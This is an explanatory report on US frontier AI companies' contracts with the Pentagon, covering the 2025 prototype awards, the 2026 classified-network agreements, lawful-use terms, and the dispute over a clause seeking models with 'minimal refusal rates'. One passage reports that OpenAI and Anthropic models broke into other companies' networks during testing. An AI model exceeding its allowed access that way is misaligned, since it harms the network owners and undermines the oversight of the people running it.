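# Frontier AI Companies and the US Defence Establishment: Classified-Network Agreements, Personnel Ties and Government Shareholdings

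## The parties, the legal tools and the history behind them

A frontier AI company is a firm that builds the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Their dealings with the US government have multiplied since 2025. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War and most people call the Pentagon, gave each of the four a prototype contract worth up to $200 million. Former officials took jobs at AI companies, and AI executives took military roles. The government became a large shareholder in the chip maker Intel, and it has used national-security powers to decide who may buy or use particular models.

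Observers disagree about how to interpret these dealings. Some see a military buying new equipment much as it always has, while others think the state is slowly absorbing the AI industry or that the industry is gaining influence over the state. The question also matters outside the United States, because foreign companies, public bodies and individuals rely on the same models but have no say over the US government, which can restrict those models.

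### The companies and the offices that buy from them

The model companies train and run their models largely on Nvidia processors, in data centres operated by cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (Google is its own cloud provider.) Some of the money comes from these firms too. By January 2024 Microsoft, already a major defence contractor, had put $13 billion into OpenAI and was reselling its tools. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, stressed this link at the time. A model company's own policy is therefore only one of the factors that determine whether its technology reaches soldiers. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, ran on classified military networks inside software from the data-analysis firm Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

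The main buyer of AI inside the Pentagon is the Super Intelligence Office, which was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026. The name changed after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and it does not mark a technical threshold. Until August 2025 the office reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The deputy secretary then moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that the move would bury the Pentagon's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now shed its administrative overhead and concentrate on delivery.

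The office runs GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 and first offered staff Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work. It also runs the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and for combining intelligence, and leads seven "pace-setting projects", one of which puts AI agents into command systems. A sister body, the Defense Innovation Unit, is the department's main contact with companies that do not usually sell to the military. In a January 2026 notice, the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) listed six organisations that Michael leads, so he oversees much of the research and buying and some of the investing. They include the research agency DARPA and the Office of Strategic Capital, which finances firms in the defence supply chain.

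Less of this structure is public than a year ago. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the AI office's website names only its head and his deputy, while earlier versions named more officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to her who manages the Maven Smart System.

### Four roles a government can play

A government can buy an industry's products and bargain over terms, exchange staff with it, own shares in some of its firms, and regulate what companies may sell and to whom. Each role is familiar on its own, as when armies buy computers or retired officials work for suppliers.

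Problems arise when one government holds several roles towards the same few firms. A company that refuses an ordinary customer's terms loses that sale, but if the customer can also declare it a security risk, it may lose business with everyone else who sells to the military. A government that owns shares in a firm profits when the firm's value rises, so it has a financial interest in favouring the firm when officials decide on an export licence or a safety rule. Hiring also connects the two sides, though less visibly. Cameron Stanley, who took over the Pentagon's AI office in January 2026, had worked at Amazon Web Services and before that had led the military's Project Maven, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Dan Driscoll left the post of Army secretary in September 2026 and joined OpenAI in November.

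There are good reasons for some of this overlap. A government that buys AI learns about the technology it regulates, and an office that buys AI needs people who have built it. Shares in subsidised companies can give taxpayers a return. Neither Stanley's nor Driscoll's career is evidence of a favour given or received. But the overlap removes the ordinary assurance that a decision made in one role was not influenced by an interest in another.

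### Contracts, networks and shares

Much of the Pentagon's new technology arrives through *other transaction agreements*, binding contracts that are exempt from many federal purchasing laws, including rules on publication, competition and pricing. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) sets out the main limits. The Pentagon may use these agreements for research, prototypes, and follow-on production of successful prototypes. Above $500 million for a prototype, or $100 million for production, its leaders must certify in writing that the work is essential to national security and notify Congress. Losing bidders have fewer places to challenge an award than under a standard contract, because Congress never set up a protest process for these agreements.

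These agreements are attractive because the two sides can negotiate the terms from scratch. A software company that has never sold to the military can keep its own accounting system and negotiate over its intellectual property. The legal definition of a prototype is also broad, and includes a novel military application of a commercial product. Use of the agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Microsoft, which legally counts as a "nontraditional" defence contractor, accounted for $1.7 billion over the last four of those years. GAO also found that the agreements provide less oversight of what contractors spend. Of 18 weapon programmes it examined, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see suppliers' costs more clearly.

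Policy has nonetheless moved towards wider use of these agreements. In March 2025 the defence secretary made them the default for a main route of buying software, and in April the president ordered a general preference for them in defence purchasing. The statutes still tie them to research and prototypes, and MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) includes loosening that tie as an option for Congress.

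Two contract terms recur in the disputes of 2026. A *usage limit* is a company's restriction on the use of its model, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. A *lawful-use term* lets the Pentagon use the model for any purpose that the department's lawyers consider lawful.

*Impact Levels* classify the computer networks on which the models run. The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, assigns Level 2 to information cleared for public release, Levels 4 and 5 to controlled but unclassified material, and Level 6 to information up to secret. Level 7 is shorthand for the most sensitive systems, though Breaking Defense calls the term only "semi-official". DISA removed the guide's section on cloud services above secret "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

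The *CHIPS Act* is a 2022 law that funds chip making and research in the United States. Congress wrote it as a subsidy programme, but its money has since paid for most of the government's stakes in chip firms. An *equity stake* is ownership of part of a company through its shares, with or without voting rights. A *warrant* is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a warrant allows purchase at $20 and the shares trade at $50, the holder can make $30 a share. If they trade at $15, the holder doesn't use the warrant and loses nothing. Some warrants take effect only if a stated event occurs, such as the sale of a factory, which makes them as much a deterrent to that event as an investment.

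The regulator's tools are blunter. A *supply-chain-risk designation* is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. It lets the Pentagon exclude that supplier's products from defence contracts. An *export-control directive* restricts the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

### From Project Maven to Google's new principles

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, under which its software identified cars, buildings and people in drone footage. Journalists revealed the work in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees replied in an open letter that once Google handed it over, the military could easily use it for those tasks. More than 4,000 employees signed and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's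 *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June Greene told her division that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

Google's break with the military was less complete than people often suggest. Google worked to the end of the contract, and Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that it probably had no right to stop sooner, because standard defence contracts oblige a supplier to keep working through a dispute. Stopping would also have damaged the performance record that officials consult before awarding new work. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Greene's division was bidding for a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract at the time. Over the next three years Google won work on detecting corrosion in Navy ships, on aircraft maintenance and on cloud services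 for the CIA.

That June, Google published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same document, it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

OpenAI's broader ban named "military and warfare" among forbidden uses until the company dropped those words on 10 January 2024. It kept a ban on using its service to harm oneself or others, with weapons development as an example. The company's spokesman described the change as part of a general effort at clarity and would not tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm excluded all military use (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, 2024). According to Army Technology, OpenAI also gave a more concrete reason, which was that it was already working with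 DARPA on tools to secure open-source software and the old wording left unclear whether that counted as "military". This is a fair reason for an exception, but it does not by itself explain deleting the whole clause.

Google's pledge lasted until February 2025, when the company removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles (Fortune, 2025). Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the new version in Google's *Responsible AI*. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

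Both reversals came before the Pentagon's prototype contracts of July 2025, so those contracts did not cause them, though the prospect of such business may have. Both were also easy, because a company can rewrite its public pledges at any time without anyone else's consent. A usage limit in a signed contract requires the other party's agreement, which makes it harder both to obtain and to drop. That is a large part of why the disputes of 2026 centred on contract wording.

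### Ordinary contracting, soft nationalisation or company influence

Analysts have read this history in three ways, and the readings diverge most when a company refuses something the government wants.

If the relationship is ordinary defence contracting, a company that refuses a deal loses that piece of business and can bid for the next. Trope comes closest to this view. He treats the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as a problem of procurement law, a dispute between buyer and supplier over the rights that come with a system, like those the armed services have had with aircraft makers for decades. In 1991 the Pentagon cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft and terminated its two contractors for default, and such firms usually go on winning contracts. Trope also quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who says that military research money "heavily created" Silicon Valley in the 1950s and 1960s, so the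 reluctance of 2018 looks like the exception. Competing suppliers, settled rules and a way back for firms that refuse would all support this view. But Trope also recounts the "threats and punitive measures" that the Pentagon used against Anthropic and that a federal court found unlawful in March 2026, which fit this view poorly.

*Soft nationalisation* means a gradual build-up of state control over AI companies through many separate measures, without the state having to own them. On this reading, if a company refuses a government demand, other parts of the government put pressure on it until it gives way. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which considers the question in light of the Anthropic dispute, finds government oversight rising in both countries. It argues that full control depends on how each government perceives the risks and on leaps in the technology,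 and warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* supports outright public ownership on different grounds, proposing to turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Such a rescue would be little evidence of gradual control for security reasons. Stronger evidence would be purchasing, security findings, export controls and shareholdings all pushing a company towards the same concession, with courts allowing it. Agencies working against each other would suggest otherwise.

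The remaining reading is that the companies are gaining influence over the state. If so, when a company refuses, the government should come round to the company's terms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes this argument most sharply in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The 2025 contracts, which The Intercept sued to obtain, call for the companies to brief the Pentagon on its own AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf calls it a conflict of interest for companies to judge the dangers of what they sell. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the firms' engineers are so closely involved in military development that the firms' public red lines deserve some doubt. Amba Kak, also of the AI Now Institute, sees the government "almost committing to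 underwrite this market no matter what".

OpenAI describes its role more modestly. It wrote in July 2026 that companies like it should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract clauses do establish access. But armies have always taken advice from their suppliers, and an invitation to advise does not prove that anyone followed the advice. The claim that suppliers influence policy needs evidence that the Pentagon changed a policy because a supplier wanted it changed, or accepted a supplier's account of a risk without checking it.

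## The 2025 prototype contracts with four AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about the AI companies' work inside the Pentagon comes from four prototype agreements that its AI office, then called CDAO, announced on 14 July 2025 (CDAO 2025). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won an award of up to $200 million to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The office wanted these for combat, intelligence and business systems. It also had a less usual stated aim, which was to improve the companies' understanding of national-security needs.

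Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. Each company described the project differently. OpenAI's agreement began a month before the others. On 16 June, OpenAI (2025) presented it mainly as help with administration, such as improving health care for service members and their families and making purchasing data easier to examine, along with cyber defence. It also said every use had to comply with its own usage policies. The Pentagon's award notice for the agreement listed "warfighting" ahead of the department's internal business.

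Anthropic was more open about the military side. It promised prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" (trained further on the Pentagon's own material) and help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) listed Google's AI chips, Agentspace software and American data centres. xAI launched a product line named Grok for Government. The Pentagon gave the company the same terms as its rivals, although an update shortly before the award had led xAI's Grok chatbot to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". During a public quarrel with xAI's owner, Elon Musk, that summer, President Trump had also threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies.

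### The ceiling and the money committed

The government may pay up to $200 million over the life of each agreement. The amount it has legally committed to pay, called an *obligation*, can be lower.

In each of the four award notices, the Pentagon valued the agreement at $200 million and obligated $1,999,998 at signing. The obligations for all four companies came to just under $8 million, about 1 per cent of the combined $800 million ceiling.

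Newer records show little change. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, dates from 31 March 2026. By then the obligated sum had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The extra dollar was probably a token payment attached to a change of terms, though the record contains no explanation. The matching HigherGov entries, *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic and *HQ08832590013* for Google, date from August 2025 and show the original $1,999,998 and an end date of July 2027.

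The journalist Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, contrasted the $2 million with "widespread claims" of a $200 million value, and found that a training contract with Cyber Command that sounded smaller had brought OpenAI more than $2 million. He also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had reached $19 billion by March 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $2 million in less than an hour and the full $200 million ceiling in about four days. The money therefore does little to explain why the companies signed these agreements, and it gave the Pentagon little financial hold over them.

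The agreements were valuable mainly as a way into further military work. The Intercept reports that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the military now runs on classified networks. The $200 million ceiling on each agreement also left room to add work by amendment. Each ceiling was well below the $500 million at which the Pentagon must notify Congress of a prototype, although the four together exceeded it.

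The recorded sums may also understate how much the military uses these models. CDAO's July announcement mentioned other ways for staff to use generative AI, including an Army workspace and the Maven Smart System. Companies have also sold access to the government very cheaply. Anthropic offered federal agencies its Claude models for $1 per user before switching to usage-based pricing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). A low obligation is therefore weak evidence that the partnership is small.

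### Tracing the agreements in public records

Even these figures are hard to find. According to Poulson, USASpending.gov, the government's main public site for federal spending, omits other transaction agreements because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for federal purchasing. Researchers relied instead on the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), a database of individual contract actions.

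A search limited to large contracts would miss OpenAI's award on HigherGov, which lists a potential value of $2.0 million and marks the award as 100 per cent funded. The $200 million figure appears separately, in the Pentagon's award notice.

xAI's award is harder to find. The fourth notice, which EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces, names a San Francisco firm called AIQ Phase LLC and does not mention xAI. Its date is the day of the Pentagon's announcement, its terms match those of the other awards, and its serial number comes directly after Anthropic's. This is almost certainly the xAI agreement, but the link is an inference, and a search of the notices for "xAI" would miss it.

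*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an article in the specialist outlet DefenseScoop, described the awards as "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contracts, a standard type under which an agency places orders as needs arise. But the official notices list fixed-amount prototype agreements, which follow different rules. When DefenseScoop asked whether the Pentagon had made any awards under the deals, an official declined to answer directly, even though the notices already showed nearly $2 million committed to each company.

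In July 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the purchasing databases, told users that search results were "available to anyone" (*FPDS Modernization Happening on July 25, 2025*, 2025). On 24 February 2026 it closed the public search on FPDS.gov and moved users to SAM.gov, where they must sign in to see any results.

GSA defended the change as modernisation. It wrote in *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) that all the old data remains available on SAM.gov, with better filters, and that people who do not want an account can use USASpending.gov. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary contracts, since anyone can open an account and users mostly lose convenience and anonymity. But if Poulson is right about what USASpending.gov leaves out, it lacks the type of agreement that the Pentagon signed with the AI companies.

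The change matters more to people who track thousands of awards at once. *FPDS Sunset*, a notice from the data vendor GovSpend to its customers, gave 31 July 2026 as the date the old automated feed would go offline. Poulson reports that the replacement service limits automated requests much more tightly. Readers can still look up an agreement they already know about, but unannounced agreements have become harder to discover. In any case, SAM.gov's search covers only unclassified contract actions.

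A listing in an official database does not prove that a payment exists. Poulson describes how the security researcher Ronald Lovelace planted fake $1 subawards to OpenAI in such databases to expose a weakness. Lovelace says he reported the problem to GSA's inspector general in mid-2025, and the false entries were still public when Poulson wrote in 2026.

### What the released papers contain

The databases give amounts and dates but not terms. The terms became public because The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' contracts. All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions.

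The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. One stated reason for the briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies". This wording could cover only military prototypes, or it could mean that private briefings affect the products a company sells to the public.

In return, the companies agreed to provide access to their best models, comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI, and brief officials on how their models perform, how customers are likely to use future ones and how quickly the technology will mature. Google also agreed to lead several seminars on responsible AI and to inform the Pentagon about the AI "tactics and techniques of adversaries", a job that would normally belong to an intelligence service. The briefings can take place in classified or unclassified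 settings.

The contracts also provide for *tabletop exercises*, in which engineers and policy staff from the companies join Pentagon officials to talk through how they would respond to a simulated situation. The aim of all this contact is "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. As in much software development, the customer tries a model, the company learns where it falls short, and the next version fits the work better. Here, the company has to learn about military operations to make those improvements.

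Risk forecasting is the most contested task. The companies agreed to hold exercises in which they predict what dangers their next models might bring and how someone might exploit them. According to the contracts, the Pentagon reasoned that AI companies have advanced forecasting methods and see new capabilities coming before anyone else, so they can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

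These clauses don't show whether the agreed briefings and exercises took place, and the government blacked out much of the rest. As the project grew, new versions of the contracts added items for the companies to deliver, but officials removed the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. This makes it difficult to know how far the work has moved from its original purpose. It is also puzzling that OpenAI's recorded payment rose by only one dollar as its tasks expanded. When The Intercept published its findings, it had received OpenAI's contract for work on classified networks but was still waiting for those of the other companies.

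Even a released document may not be the final version. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. One was a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement that contained a disputed clause on how the models should respond to military requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed this was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Within days the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. OpenAI says that it had rejected the clause and that the document was an earlier draft. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without the signed text, which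 neither the government nor OpenAI provided.

Congress has stronger powers than a newspaper to demand such papers, but a new executive order makes those powers harder to use. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026, requires federal contractors to tell the White House and the agency that hired them about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the administration considers privileged (confidential to the executive branch). A company that does not comply risks losing its contracts or being barred from future ones, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026).

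The administration argues that members of Congress have intruded on executive privilege by "harassing private companies". Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful". *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to resist Congress. The courts may have to decide how far it covers a contractor's files. Advice on Pentagon strategy and briefings on future risks are communications with the executive branch, so the administration could claim privilege over the records that would show how much influence the AI companies have had.

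### Whether suppliers should advise the buyer

The Pentagon's case for these exchanges is that its officials lack knowledge the companies have. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the models change several times a year, so officials who write requirements without consulting the builders are likely to ask for the wrong thing. CDAO said it wanted the companies' "talent" as well as their technology. Clark reported in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* that CDAO had already launched frontier AI pilots through a unit meant to put new systems into service quickly.

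Competition with China adds urgency to the argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* holds that the military race will depend on which country adopts AI faster, and rejects as a "false dichotomy" the idea that speed and responsible use conflict. Anthropic similarly argued in its announcement that democracies need to keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse. Hiring four rivals may also help protect the Pentagon from exaggerated claims, because officials can compare one company's account of its model with those of three competitors that have an incentive to correct it. This works less well for claims that benefit all four, such as the claim that the Pentagon should buy more AI.

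Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who sees a conflict of interest in the forecasting work, also objects to the forecasts themselves. She told The Intercept that those the companies have published so far offer little evidence and dwell on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or threats to human existence. She worries about more ordinary failures, and warned in the DefenseScoop article that models invent facts and that small errors in routine office work can accumulate until they affect intelligence or a military decision. Outsiders can sometimes extract the data used to fine-tune a model by studying its answers, which is a risk for Anthropic's plan to train prototypes on Pentagon data. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode followed a change that xAI's staff had made to the model's instructions, and Khlaaf took it as proof that a supplier can alter what a military system tells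 its users.

She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and asked whether such firms should help design safeguards. The example partly weakens her argument, because the companies themselves made the incidents public, which shows that self-reporting can produce unflattering information. But a company chooses what to look for and when to publish, and a customer that relies on its reports cannot know what is missing.

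Sophia Goodfriend bases her doubts about the companies' red lines on the claim that the companies work far more closely with the military than the public understood. The evidence for this varies by company. Anthropic had announced in July 2025 that it would exchange technical insights and help with risk forecasting, but had not mentioned advising on strategy. OpenAI had mentioned giving government customers "insight into what's coming next", and Google's announcement was mostly about products. None of the three told the public about tabletop exercises or briefings on military threats.

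Goodfriend argues that the contracts are hard to reconcile with the companies' red lines because they refer to "autonomous systems", while the companies say they oppose fully autonomous weapons. That phrase is too broad to prove a contradiction, since it also covers unarmed drones and software that runs without supervision. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. Whether the 2026 contract terms secure those limits is a separate dispute, and Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon ended because it insisted on firmer ones.

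Much of the disagreement is about whether the Pentagon can check what the companies tell it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the first military-wide AI centre, told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model has to come from both the company's tests and the government's own. He supports experimenting with these models. When asked about vetting, a defence official said only that the department was "exercising risk management practices" and refused to elaborate. Shanahan called this a missed opportunity to explain how the Pentagon would test the models.

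There were reasons to doubt that the government was doing its part of the work properly. Khlaaf noted that the Pentagon had recently cut the staff of its operational testing office in half, and that a proper assessment usually takes much longer than these contracts took to arrange. The Brennan Center judged the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate from the start and warned that they might weaken further under Trump. The official's statement did include a commitment to assess the models' risks during the prototype phase, so tests may have followed even though none was published in the summer of 2025.

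Access is the other limit. Shanahan wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. With those, he said, the government could do "a lot more than just getting access to the model itself". An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company did not share them, and the other three companies did not reply. Without the weights, a tester can question a model and score its answers, but has to rely on the company for most information about how the model works inside.

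## The 2026 agreements to run AI on classified networks

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the networks used for the US military's most sensitive intelligence, weapons and battlefield work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to run their AI on these networks. Anthropic was not included because it had refused a lawful-use term and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk.

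The term had become department policy in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* by Jessica Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. His memo also told them to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording is broad enough to cover both limits in a supplier's contract and limits in the software itself, such as training a model to refuse some requests or filtering them. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as its makers intended.

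### What the eight companies agreed to

On the morning of 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and it added Oracle a few hours later. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, all eight will help deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". The announcement gave no contract text, prices or dates. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that Pentagon spokespeople did not respond to a request for more information, so it was unclear which companies already had permission to run on the classified networks.

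Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that day that the suppliers included makers of open-source models, makers of proprietary models, and infrastructure companies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply the proprietary models GPT, Gemini and Grok. Michael named Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure providers. Oracle (2026) described its part as cloud capacity on which the Pentagon can run any model, along with AI features inside its business software.

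Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, works on open models, which customers can download and run themselves. Nvidia makes chips but also publishes open models, so it probably belongs in the same group, though the announcement did not specify what it would supply. Open models fit the lawful-use policy especially well because, once the Pentagon runs a copy on its own machines, the maker has no technical means of monitoring or blocking what the model does.

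Several of these relationships predated the announcement. xAI, now part of SpaceX, and OpenAI had signed in February, and Google in the last week of April. Oracle runs government cloud regions cleared for secret and top-secret work, and Microsoft and Amazon were long-standing suppliers. Reflection was the newcomer, and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out to Hegseth in July that it had not yet released a model to the public.

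Michael defended using several suppliers, arguing that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude, which officials admitted to Axios in February, supports his argument. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the agreements "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that much of the Pentagon's work is paperwork, and that staff who can compare several models' answers learn that the systems differ. She added that any large benefit would depend on training people against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

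Officials also hoped, less publicly, that the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the lawful-use term, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. The two motives are compatible because a buyer with eight suppliers depends less on each one, so each has less power to insist on a usage limit.

### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

On 23 February an Axios source described OpenAI and the Pentagon as "not close to getting a deal". They signed four days later, on the day Hegseth announced his action against Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". It is the best documented of the classified-network agreements, because OpenAI published some of the clauses and The Intercept later obtained a redacted copy.

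OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three ways the Pentagon may not use the company's models: for mass domestic surveillance, to steer autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions, as a "social credit" system would. OpenAI claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters and monitoring software that OpenAI controls. The stack includes *classifiers*, which flag or block forbidden requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances also work on the deployment.

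The published clauses are narrower than the three limits. They allow use "for all lawful purposes". They forbid the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On surveillance, the first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders.

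Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees then signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. The limit on bought data is the most substantial of those published, because OpenAI seems to have won a restriction on something the law permits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, according to legal experts, agencies may lawfully buy such data from brokers and analyse it with AI. The restriction covers only "U.S. persons and nationals", so it leaves out most people outside the United States.

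OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use its services without a new agreement. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon. The assurance appears in OpenAI's summary but not in the contract wording it quoted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it binds the Pentagon. It also covers only intelligence agencies. Poulson notes that OpenAI's $3.5 million training contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, was active when the company published the assurance. That contract is consistent with the assurance because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency. But the NSA and Cyber Command have been close enough for one officer, Paul Nakasone, to lead both at once, and he now sits on OpenAI's board.

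The copy that The Intercept obtained, dated 27 February, adds two things that OpenAI's account left vague or omitted. One clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but the clause gives these engineers the job of helping government employees install and use the system. An engineer in a command headquarters would be well placed to notice misuse, but secrecy rules would prevent them from describing it in public. Altman also told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

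The copy also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It may set out who monitors the system and whether OpenAI can block a use. Much of the value of OpenAI's safeguards depends on those points. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that their terms differ, because The Intercept had not yet received the two companies' contracts for classified work.

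### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's documents also started an argument over what the company had signed. An updated version of its 2025 prototype agreement, numbered P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". According to The Intercept, these are defined as models designed for national-security use that "have minimal refusal rates". Commercial chatbots are designed to refuse some requests, and the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept's reporters asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes.

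The main evidence that OpenAI agreed to the clause is a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, that records OpenAI's agreement to the contents of P00003. The government also released the clause in response to a request for final contracts only. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version but later retracted the confirmation.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'", and that the Pentagon removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" in the release of the files. He promised to explain how a draft had got past the Pentagon's records officers and lawyers,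 then stopped answering the reporters.

Evans's denial is broader than Bliss's. Bliss's would still be true if a later version had replaced a signed one containing the phrase, but Evans's covers every version OpenAI ever agreed to, so the signature of 6 February bears more directly on his. The signature could be genuine and his denial true, because a draft may well carry the number of the amendment it was meant to become. The final text of P00003 would settle the matter. The later amendment of 27 February has the same heading on Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

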